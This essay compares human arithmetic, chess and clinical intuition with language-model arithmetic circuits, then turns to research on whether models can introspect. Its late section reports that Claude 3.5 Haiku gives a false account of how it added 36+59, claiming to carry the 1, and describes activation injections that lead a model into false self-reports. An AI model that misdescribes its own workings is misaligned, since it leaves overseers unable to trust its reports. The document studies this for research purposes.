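Psychologists long assumed that adults had finished this process. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, tested the assumption on 60 students and 60 older adults, who each solved 40 one-digit sums and said after each one how they had got the answer. Besides remembering and counting, they sometimes used decomposition, which means turning a sum into an easier one, as when someone turns 6+9 into 5+10. The experiment in *Give or Take* (2025) also asked its participants for their methods, but had them alternate between sentences and arithmetic:

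| Participants | Remembered | Decomposed | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Geary and Wiley) | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Older adults (Geary and Wiley) | 98% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Participants in *Give or Take* | 63% | 10% | 24% |

Half of the students used more than one method, and they chose sensibly. Only a quarter of the sums contained a 9, which is easy to round up to 10, but those sums accounted for 70% of the students' decompositions. The students also used decomposition and counting more often as the sums got larger.

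LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) found a sharper difference by size. The 16 adults in their study reported remembering the answer on more than 80% of sums up to 10, but on only 47% of larger ones, excluding sums of two equal numbers. The researchers concluded that the problem-size effect comes mainly from people using slower methods on larger sums. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on which sums are tested, and other work has found that asking people about their methods changes the methods they use.

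People can also be wrong about how they got an answer, but Geary and Wiley's timings broadly support what students reported. Students took 372 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number when they said they had counted, a plausible speed for silent counting, and 25 milliseconds longer when they said they had remembered the answer.

Siegler had already shown that averages can hide such a mixture. In a 1987 study, he timed children from kindergarten to second grade as they solved addition problems and asked how they had solved each one. Averaged over all trials, solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as they would if every child always counted up from the larger one. Many earlier studies had found the same pattern and concluded that children did this. Yet the children reported counting up on only 36% of trials. They reported five methods in all, and most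 children used at least three. On trials where they said they had counted up, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times, and on the others it never explained as much as 40%. Averaging a circuit over many prompts can mislead in the same way.

People use still more methods for two-digit sums. Lemaire and Brun found in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* that third and fifth graders used nine strategies in all on sums like 34+68, and that the older children each used more of them. For 43+26, a child might add 40+20+6+3 or 46+20+3. Such methods are exact, but few follow the school procedure of adding the ones and carrying.

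### Remembering or very fast counting

Barrouillet and Thevenot challenge the belief that adults recall the answers to the smallest sums from memory. They timed 91 students who solved each of the 16 sums of numbers from 1 to 4 six times. Apart from sums of two equal numbers, which were faster, response times rose almost linearly, by about 20 milliseconds for each unit in the total. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that differences in practice could produce this. When people recognise words, a fiftyfold difference in word frequency changes response times by only about 15 milliseconds, yet the students took over 90 milliseconds longer on 2+4 than on 2+1, and both are very common sums. They propose that people move rapidly along an internal number sequence, taking three steps and then two more for 3+2.

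Fayol and Thevenot (2012) found that adults added faster when they saw the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Seeing the multiplication sign early did not help with multiplication. A plus sign alone can't remind anyone of a particular answer, but it could start a general procedure, so this result also suggests that adults use a procedure to add.

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, extended the test to all 81 sums of numbers from 1 to 9 with 90 adults, and focused on the 51 who said they simply remembered nearly all the small sums. Their response time increased by 46 milliseconds for each extra unit in the total when both numbers were 4 or less, but did not increase with the total for other sums between 7 and 10 (leaving out equal numbers and sums with a 1). Four is about the number of items people can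 attend to at once. The researchers concluded that people count through quantities up to that limit so fast that they mistake the result for a memory, and that they may well remember the answers to larger sums.

Defenders of retrieval have reanalysed these data. If people counted through the whole total, 1+4 and 2+3 should take the same time, since both come to 5, but people who said they remembered the answer were 48 milliseconds faster on 1+4. The defenders also think the boundary at 4 is mostly a result of how the sums were grouped. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, reply that the boundary disappears only if sums that come to 9 or 10 are left out, and that the defenders' own model, in which similar sums interfere with one another in memory, wrongly predicts a size effect for those larger sums. They don't address the difference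 between 1+4 and 2+3, which is the harder objection.

Practice provides a more direct test, because practising a procedure should speed up every problem that uses it. Campbell, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic* (2016) with sums that people have to count through, such as B+5, where one recites C, D, E, F, G. Practising some of these sums made people faster at others they had not practised. Researchers then ran the equivalent test on ordinary sums, in three experiments with 108 people altogether. Practising 4+3 made people faster at 4+3 but not at 4+2 or 4+1. This is good evidence for retrieval, and it is hard to explain by saying that adults were already as fast as they could be, since repetition still helped.

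Brain imaging has not settled whether people remember the answers to very small sums or count to them automatically. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that a region in the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older, and interprets this as counting that has become automatic. Brain studies that depend on people's reports can't separate automatic counting from remembering, as the paper's discussion notes, because people would describe both as just knowing the answer.

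Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept that solution times generally rise with the size of the numbers, that adults use several methods, and that they more often calculate deliberately when a sum is above 10. They disagree about what happens in the fraction of a second before an educated adult says that 3+2 is 5. More broadly, *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes the way the brain carries out elementary arithmetic as still largely unknown after decades of research.

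### Rough size and exact answers

As described so far, people use different methods on different sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, uses its paths on the same sum at the same time. There is evidence that people do something similar, from experiments that ask them to judge whether a completed sum is true.

People reject 2+2=9 faster than 2+2=5. Psychologists call this the split effect, after the gap between the true answer and the proposed one. The simplest account of how people check a sum is that they work out the answer and compare it with the proposed one. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) argue that this account is incomplete, because people seem to reject wildly wrong answers as implausible without working out the right one. The split effect alone doesn't prove this, since someone who had already worked out 4 might still find it easier to tell 4 from 9 than from 5.

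You can also sometimes tell that an answer is wrong from its parity, without adding, because the sum of two numbers is even if both are even or both are odd, and otherwise odd. Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people reject a wrong answer faster when it breaks this rule. Both 5 and 9 break the rule for 2+2, so parity can't explain why 9 is easier to reject. There is less evidence for the parity effect than for the split effect. According to *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition*, Krueger and Hallford's was the only earlier study of the parity effect in addition, although the effect is well documented in multiplication.

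Neither the distance check nor the parity check always determines how quickly people respond. Zbrodoff and Logan cite their own earlier finding that people are slower to reject 3+4=12 than 3+4=11. Both checks should make 12 easier to reject, because it is further from 7 and it is even when the answer must be odd. But 12 is also the product of 3 and 4, and remembering that apparently interferes. Several processes therefore affect the same decision, including recall of a product when the problem is a sum.

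Brain damage can impair exact arithmetic while leaving some ability to approximate. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* describes N., a former salesman with extensive damage to the left side of his brain. When the neuropsychologist Stanislas Dehaene asked him what 2 plus 2 was, he answered 3. He couldn't choose between 3, 4 and 5 as the answer, but he could rule out 9 as too large. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen published the case in 1991.

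A case like this doesn't establish two systems on its own, since approximation may simply be easier and so survive more damage. Dehaene and his colleagues think that people store multiplication facts as memorised phrases but use a sense of quantity to subtract and approximate. If so, patients who lose multiplication but keep subtraction should still be able to approximate, and patients with the reverse pattern should not. Finding both patterns would be stronger evidence, because difficulty alone can't easily explain losses in both directions.

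Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues looked for the same division in healthy people in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999). They trained people who spoke both Russian and English on a set of sums in one of the two languages. Some had to choose the exact answer from two close numbers, and others had to choose the number nearest to the answer. When tested in the other language, people were slower at the exact sums but not at the approximate ones, which suggests that they had stored the exact answers in a form tied to words. In brain scans, exact sums produced more activity in left-hemisphere areas involved in language, and approximation produced more in the parietal lobes on both sides. Because people were told which task to do, the experiment shows that they have two ways of handling a sum, but not that both operate whenever they try to find an exact answer.

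### How far this resembles 36+59

The magnitude path in Claude 3.5 Haiku rules out answers of the wrong size, as people seem to do with 2+2=9. The units path narrows down the last digit. Some models also represent parity, a cruder fact about the same digit. For example, Zhou and colleagues found waves of period 2 in GPT-2-XL. The two kinds of arithmetic can also fail separately. After Lindsey and colleagues disrupted its units path, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, which was the right size but incorrect, much like N.'s answer of 3.

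A rough size and parity aren't enough to produce an answer. A person who knew only that 36+59 was an odd number from 88 to 97 would have five candidates, while a model that computes the last digit as well as the range has one. People use size and parity to reject a proposed answer, and the evidence doesn't show that they combine them to find one. Their exact arithmetic, whether it is memory or fast counting, gives the complete answer to a small sum. An adult who lost her sense of size could presumably still say that 2+2 is 4 if she had memorised it, whereas the model without its magnitude path would have only the last digit of 36+59.

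The similarity is even weaker for two-digit sums, because most of the human experiments used one-digit ones. A person who doesn't remember 36+59 usually works it out in steps, for instance by adding 60 and taking away 1, and holds the intermediate results in mind. The model answers in one forward pass, which goes through the same layers for 2+2 as for 47+48. Larger sums therefore don't take it longer, and researchers have to look for an equivalent of the problem-size effect in its errors.

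People and models also learn to answer quickly in different ways. In Siegler and Shrager's account, children first work out a sum by counting, which is slow but reliable, and correct counts build up their memory of the answer until they no longer need to count. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier procedure like this in Pythia-6.9B. The model didn't have to work out the answers to learn them, because people had written them in its training text.

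### What chess players see

Adults have practised small sums since childhood, and experts in other fields also answer fast after long practice. Psychologists have studied such experts most closely in chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On a first look at positions from the middle of a game, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, so his advantage could not have come from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one unit.

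The study had only three players, too few to detect a small difference. Gobet and Simon pooled a number of experiments in 1996 and found that stronger players do keep a slight advantage on random boards, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns.

Reingold, Charness and colleagues tracked players' eyes in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001). They found that experts took in a much larger part of the board at a glance than weaker players did, but only when the position was realistic. In another task, players had to decide whether a king was in check on a nine-square board. The experts moved their eyes less and more often looked between the pieces instead of at them. They seemed to see the relation between an attacker and a king directly, while a beginner has to look at each piece and work out where it can move.

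Recognition explains how a chess master can find a good move in seconds, but it doesn't explain all of a master's skill. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' games at normal and rapid speeds and found more and larger mistakes in the rapid games. Grandmasters evidently use the extra time in slower games to work out variations and catch errors they would make by recognition alone.

### When experts can trust their intuition

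Simon thought that intuition was just recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored knowledge. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts at work, both accepted this description but had drawn opposite conclusions about how far to trust experts. Klein had interviewed fire commanders, who seldom compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of one plan that usually works and imagined carrying it out, changing or replacing it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had seen confident professionals make predictions that were no better than chance.

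In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, as do many decisions in firefighting and nursing, though those environments are less regular. Predicting the price of a single share or political events many years ahead fails the first condition, because there are hardly any stable cues to learn. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions hold.

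The conditions concern whether a judgment is likely to be right and reveal little about the process behind it. In Klein's cases, the commander comes up with a plan through recognition and then tests it in his imagination, so his judgment combines a fast step and a slow one. When he reports that the plan came to him at once, he is describing only the fast step.

Medical diagnosis has a similar mixture. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed doctors working through simulated cases for *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). The doctors formed a few hypotheses early, on very little information, then asked questions to test them. Successful and less successful doctors used much the same method, and a doctor who did well on one case often did badly on another, which suggests that knowledge of the particular disease mattered more than general diagnostic skill.

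Some of that knowledge consists of remembered cases. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed doctors photographs of skin conditions and later tested them on new photographs. The doctors diagnosed a condition more accurately if they had seen a similar-looking example of it earlier, even though they had also learned the general rules for identifying it. A resemblance to the wrong disease should also mislead them. The speed at which they learn which resemblances to trust would then depend on feedback. A dermatologist who gets a biopsy result within days is better placed to learn this than a doctor who never hears what happened to the patient.

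## The argument that humans use heuristics too

A fire commander who recognises a type of fire and a doctor who recognises a rash may both be using rules of thumb, and most people would still say that they are reasoning. Defenders of language models use such cases to answer the debunking argument. Their reply, often called the parity argument, runs:

1. People often reach answers by heuristics.
2. They are sometimes reasoning when they do so.
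3. So an answer that comes from heuristics can be a product of reasoning.
4. So finding heuristics behind a model's answer doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning.

People often state step 2 more loosely, as the claim that humans can reason. That is true, but it doesn't support step 3, because some things humans do, such as sneezing, aren't products of reasoning.

Step 1 is easier to defend for expert judgment than for arithmetic. Adults seem to work out 3+4 exactly, either from memory or by fast counting, and use rough checks mainly to reject wrong answers.

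### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that the sceptic's argument proves too much. The stronger form of that argument depends on the premise that answers produced by heuristics never come from reasoning. This would mean that the commander and the doctor weren't reasoning either, so anyone who thinks they were must reject the premise. One such human case is enough, even if the model's heuristics don't resemble human ones.

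The parity argument is less effective against the five-step version of the debunking argument, which concludes only that we have no support for the claim that the model reasons. The five-step version would imply that the doctor's quick diagnoses are no evidence of reasoning once we know that recognition explains them. But it also depends on there being no other evidence, and in her case there is plenty. She can order a test, say what result would change her mind, and drop her first idea. So a sceptic can accept the parity argument and still hold that right answers to two-digit sums are poor evidence that a model reasons.

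The strong conclusion, that models reason as people do, doesn't follow from the four steps. An astrologer and a cardiologist both use rules of thumb, but that doesn't make their methods alike. Supporting the strong conclusion takes evidence that people and models use similar processes, or at least succeed and fail in similar ways.

### Measuring other minds against an inflated picture of people

Buckner argues in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) that researchers who compare other minds with ours often start with an inflated view of human minds. He calls this mistake anthropofabulation. It combines two biases: defining a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability counts, and exaggerating what people typically do.

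Buckner's main case is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. To credit an animal with this ability, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues require it to track mental states reliably across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on the ability in most of their everyday dealings. Buckner objects that such a standard describes exceptional human performance, and that researchers need not reserve the term "theory of mind" for it.

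To correct unfair comparisons, Buckner proposes "Hume's Dictum", named after a passage in which David Hume complained that philosophers explain thinking by supposing a subtlety beyond animals, children and even ordinary adults. On this standard, a fair comparison uses criteria that both sides could in principle meet, and avoids verbal tests unless language is part of the ability in question. It gives both sides comparable experience and support, unlike some experiments in which human children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. It treats what people say about their own thinking as potentially misleading data, and it sets the pass mark at what children and ordinary adults typically do.

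These rules don't guarantee a conclusion in the animal's favour. Buckner notes that an inflated standard sometimes gives the right answer by luck, and that researchers can still study exceptional human abilities under a separate name.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that two criticisms of deep neural networks rest on unfair comparisons with people. The first is that networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that people undercount the examples they learn from. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant gets at least 6,000 views of a new toy in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. The second criticism is that image classifiers confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar list could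 predict the classifiers' choices with high accuracy.

Buckner also distrusts words like "genuine" and "real" when applied to mental abilities, because critics can redefine them whenever a machine passes a test. Some critics have held that real learning requires being able to formally demonstrate what one has learned, which implies that children don't really learn to walk. The same warning applies to Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim that models can't do "genuine" logical reasoning, unless they can explain what they mean by the word.

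Buckner's 2021 paper offers language models a weaker defence than people sometimes suppose. It doesn't address linguistic behaviour, or the objections that networks can't compose new representations on the fly, transfer what they learn to very different tasks, or tell causes from correlations. Sceptics about reasoning in language models rely on similar objections. Buckner also says that he isn't trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and people, so his argument supports only the weak conclusion. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends the charge of bias to judgements about language models. It suggests that machine-learning researchers acquire this bias because they reasonably want to avoid the opposite one, which is crediting models with human abilities on too little evidence.

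By Buckner's criteria, it would be unfair to require column addition with a carry before crediting a model with reasoning about 36+59, because people often add two-digit numbers in other ways. Requiring some sequence of steps would be fair for that sum, since an ordinary adult usually needs several, but unfair for 3+4. The model and the person should also be compared under similar conditions. A model that answers in a single forward pass is better compared with someone who has to answer at a glance, and a model that may write out its steps with an adult who has ten seconds to think.

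### Errors that people and models share

A closely related argument concerns mistakes instead of mechanisms. When models fail on easy puzzles, their defenders often reply that people fail in similar ways and we still credit people with reasoning. Millière and Buckner discuss this form of the parity argument in their survey and support it with research on content effects, in which the subject matter of a logic problem changes how well people solve it.

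People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Many would accept "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly", even though the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They find it easier when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers.

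Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, both on these two kinds of problem and on a third, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also believable. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

The fact that people make similar errors helps the defender against the claim that sensitivity to content proves a system doesn't reason. Millière and Buckner suggest that in people, content effects arise when associations tied to a particular subject help or interfere with a general inference. The same could happen in a model that has a general procedure. But a model without one could also show the effect, because text with believable conclusions is more probable. So Millière and Buckner don't think the similar errors settle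 whether models reason. They say that researchers have to look beyond behaviour, and they turn to studies of how models track variables and process syllogisms internally.

### Different errors behind similar scores

Similar scores are even weaker evidence that models and people work alike. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues consider the evidence that neural networks recognise objects the way people do remarkably weak. Many researchers suppose that the two work similarly because networks now recognise objects about as well as people. Recent experiments on reasoning show how people and models can differ in ways that overall scores don't capture.

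Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions about two causes of one effect. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make you less sure that it rained, which psychologists call explaining away. If you don't know whether the lawn is wet, and rain and the sprinkler are independent, learning that the sprinkler was on shouldn't change how sure you are that it rained. People tend to explain away too little, and to treat one cause as evidence for the other even when the task presents them as independent.

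Most of the models explained away much more strongly than the students, whose belief in one cause fell by only about 10 percentage points when they learned of the other. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, though a minority shared the human bias of linking them.

To compare strategies, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's answers and to the students':

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

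C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Most models treated the stated causes as strong and b as small. The students gave more weight to unmentioned causes. In that case their weak explaining away may not be a mistake. Here is what the formula implies for someone who reasons without error, with values chosen for illustration and each cause equally likely to be present or absent beforehand:

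| Strength of each stated cause | Chance of an unmentioned cause producing the effect | Belief in rain if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off | Belief in rain if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 54% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

Someone who thinks the stated causes are weak and others are common should explain away about as little as the students did. The formula can't justify their other habit, because it treats the causes as independent. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, which may have affected people and models differently. They also tested only this one causal structure.

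The results count against the strong conclusion, since most of these models learned from human text without picking up the human pattern. They are also a problem for sceptics, because here the models behaved more like rule-followers than the people did. But answers alone can't show whether a model has one general rule or many narrow rules that give the same answers.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found a split between two skills. In their game, one of four buttons is biased and lights up red 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons hidden in each round, and then names the biased one. Each red result multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and each green result divides them by 5. A perfect player would win 67.8% of games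 on average. The 46 people who finished the experiment won about 61%, as did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini.

The researchers then separated losses from pressing uninformative buttons from losses from misjudging the evidence. Several models that reasoned at length before answering judged the evidence at least as well as people. But every model chose buttons less well than people did, and the gap was statistically significant in all but one condition. In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, extra reasoning reduced losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor button choice by only 3.0. People played through a graphical interface that blocked invalid moves, while the models played in text, which may explain part of the gap in button choice.

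*Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, an older post by researchers who tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, reports that the middle generation made a well-known human mistake. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but those models preferred the answer 10 cents. The latest models in the study got such problems right more often than people did. The questions that were hardest for people were not necessarily hardest for the models, in contrast to what Lampinen and colleagues found with different problems. Whether models and people find the same questions hard may therefore depend on the task.

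### Whether people have something that models lack

A sceptic can grant the weak conclusion and argue that human heuristics belong to a larger ability. Someone unsure of 36+59 can add it in columns and check the result, so her quick answers are shortcuts for a method she also has. Defenders reply that models can write out steps too. In the experiments by Dettki and Guiomar, though, the researchers usually decided whether a model did so. The students Geary and Wiley tested decided for themselves, and used slower methods more often as the sums got larger. To test for the same ability in a model, researchers could let it choose whether to answer at once or write out steps, and check whether it writes them out mainly for sums it would otherwise get wrong.

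Even if models lack this sense of when to switch, it is unclear what that implies about any particular quick answer. A person's ability to check her answers shows that she can reason, but not that she was reasoning when she answered without checking.

Another objection is that people's heuristics serve their goals and are based on perception, while a model's rules only had to improve its predictions of text. A fire commander's intuitions come from experience of real fires, and a bad guess can kill him. Buckner would accept part of this. He thinks that human learning depends on a body and on many kinds of feedback, such as fatigue, surprise and embarrassment, and he recommends giving networks more of them. But the objection is weaker for arithmetic, where both the adult and the model deal with written symbols. More importantly, a sceptic who appeals to goals and perception is no longer relying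 on the debunking argument from circuits, because the same objection would apply to a model that used no heuristics and added perfectly in columns.

The parity argument also doesn't show that a test score means the same thing for a model as for a person. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that a test can measure an ability well in people and badly in AI systems, which work by very different mechanisms.

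Finally, someone can accept that people and models are alike but conclude that nobody reasons when doing quick arithmetic. This denies step 2, at least for sums. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a fluent adder may be moving from one thought to another by association. Povinelli took a similar position on social understanding when he kept his demanding definition and conceded that adults often don't meet it.

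Buckner objects to definitions like this on practical grounds. A definition that fits few cases is useful only if it explains a great deal about them, and one that excludes most everyday thinking reveals little about how people or animals usually solve problems. A sceptic about arithmetic can answer that the definition isn't so narrow, since people still reason whenever they work out 36+59 in steps. But by that definition, Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't reasoning when it gives 95 in a single pass, and neither is an adult who says at once that 3+4 is 7. Since we don't conclude from the adult's quick answer that she can't reason, we can't conclude from the circuit behind the model's quick answer that the model can't reason.

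## When a model misdescribes how it got its answer

An adult who is asked how she knew that 3+4 is 7 will probably say that she just knew. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a fuller explanation of its own quick arithmetic, but the explanation is false. Some people think this is stronger evidence against reasoning than the heuristics are, because someone who misdescribes how she got an answer seems not to know what she is doing.

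When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to explain briefly how it had got 95 from 36+59, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how it produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same groups of features as when the model was given only the sum, so it hadn't switched to adding in columns when asked in ordinary language.

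They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain and to calculate in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating the many explanations of column addition in its training text, which helps it predict that text. Training also adjusts the model until it gets sums right, and this produces the two paths. Nothing in this process rewards the model for explanations that match its circuits, and the people who wrote the text were describing their own methods.

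This is plausible, but it needs a test. Researchers could suppress the units path again, so that the model answers 98, and ask it how it got that answer. An imitated explanation would probably still mention carrying the 1, whereas one based on the model's internal activity should change.

The question is also ambiguous, since someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want a justification. The model's reply is a correct derivation of 95 and would satisfy someone who wanted to check the sum, but it misdescribes what the model did.

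### Whether models can detect their own internal states

A model writes its explanation in later forward passes, but attention layers in those passes can read the internal activity that the model stored for previous tokens. So the model may have information about its two paths when it explains itself, and not use it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This causal link must be internal, so that the model isn't just inferring its state from its own earlier text. Finally, the model must recognise the state as its own, not just produce a word that the state makes likely.

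The explanation about carrying the 1 is inaccurate, but even an accurate explanation might not meet the causal condition. A newer model trained on articles about Claude 3.5 Haiku could generate the correct explanation, that it combined an estimate with a last digit, from those articles rather than from its own internal computation.

To test the causal condition, Lindsey changed the model's state and checked whether its report changed. He recorded the activity just before the model replied to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered a different prompt, in which he explained that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the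 word correctly.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't just making it more likely to agree. But when Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

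Some failures resemble the addition case. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. He also injected random patterns that stood for no particular concept. With a stronger injection, the model noticed 9 out of 100, but he saw no pattern in the concepts it named and suspects that it made them up. A model can therefore correctly report an injection but misidentify what was injected.

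Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a model explaining an answer it has already given. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply, and in the next turn the model said that it had been an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So a model's later account of its answer can depend on its stored activity, but the account was false here because the injected pattern gave the model a false record of its intentions.

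*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar result in an open model, Qwen-32B. The researchers altered only the activity that the model stored during the first turn of a conversation, so it had to use that record to detect the change later. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises the possibility that such models only detect that something is odd, and cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. Lindsey did find that models could repeat a sentence correctly while reporting an unrelated concept that he had injected as they read it.

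Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, which seemed to use information that its past behaviour didn't reveal. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

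Even the successes don't show that a model can describe how it adds. Noticing "dust" means detecting one concept, but to describe the two paths, the model would have to report which features influenced which others.

### Training models to explain their own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested something closer to that. They ran experiments on Qwen3-8B and trained a copy of the model to predict the results. One task used activation patching on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", with the same sentence about Rome as the altered prompt. The copy had to predict whether the original model's answer would change, and to what. Another task added a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to predict whether the hint changed the answer.

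They compared this copy with an untrained Qwen3-8B and with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on the same data about Qwen. These are the percentages of predictions that were right in every part:

| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Effect of patching | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

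Before it was trained to do so, Qwen could barely predict what would change its answers. Training helped a lot, but much of the gain came from learning how models like Qwen respond, since Llama could also learn to predict Qwen's responses. Qwen's advantage in predicting its own behaviour was about 10 points on patching and 25 on hints. Strictly speaking, the trained copy was describing the original model rather than itself, because training had changed it.

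Two other studies found that training helps. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the input word that a separate method had identified as most important. The models' explanations became more faithful on all three tasks tested, with signs of improvement on new tasks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a little extra training raised detection of injected concepts to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, with no false alarms.

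Nobody in these studies trained a model to describe its arithmetic. Researchers could create the training data by suppressing the units path on thousands of sums and recording the answers. If the model learned to predict those results for new sums better than a different model could, it would have some knowledge of its own method.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues look for the internal activity that a model is able to report. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity there affects the final layer, from which the model picks its next token:

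J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is that token or any later one. The researchers used the average over 1,000 texts to find the pattern in each layer that makes the model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the models' activity.

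Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "Soccer" was active, and when they swapped this for the "Rugby" pattern, the model said "Rugby". They then split the activity for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped one part at a time. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which contained over 90% of the variation, did so in 5% of trials.

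A model's reports can also change without its performance changing. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, the model continued a text with lines of even width, and no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

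These results support part of Anthropic's diagnosis of the addition case, that a model can rely on different internal activity when it does a task and when it talks about it. They don't show that the difference comes from the model imitating explanations.

They also count against the idea that a model's reports have nothing to do with its thinking. The researchers defined the J-space by its effects on words, so it was bound to have some connection with verbal report. It was less predictable that the same patterns would carry the unspoken steps of multi-step questions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider", and replacing this with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues could redirect Sonnet 4.5's answer this way 70% of the time.

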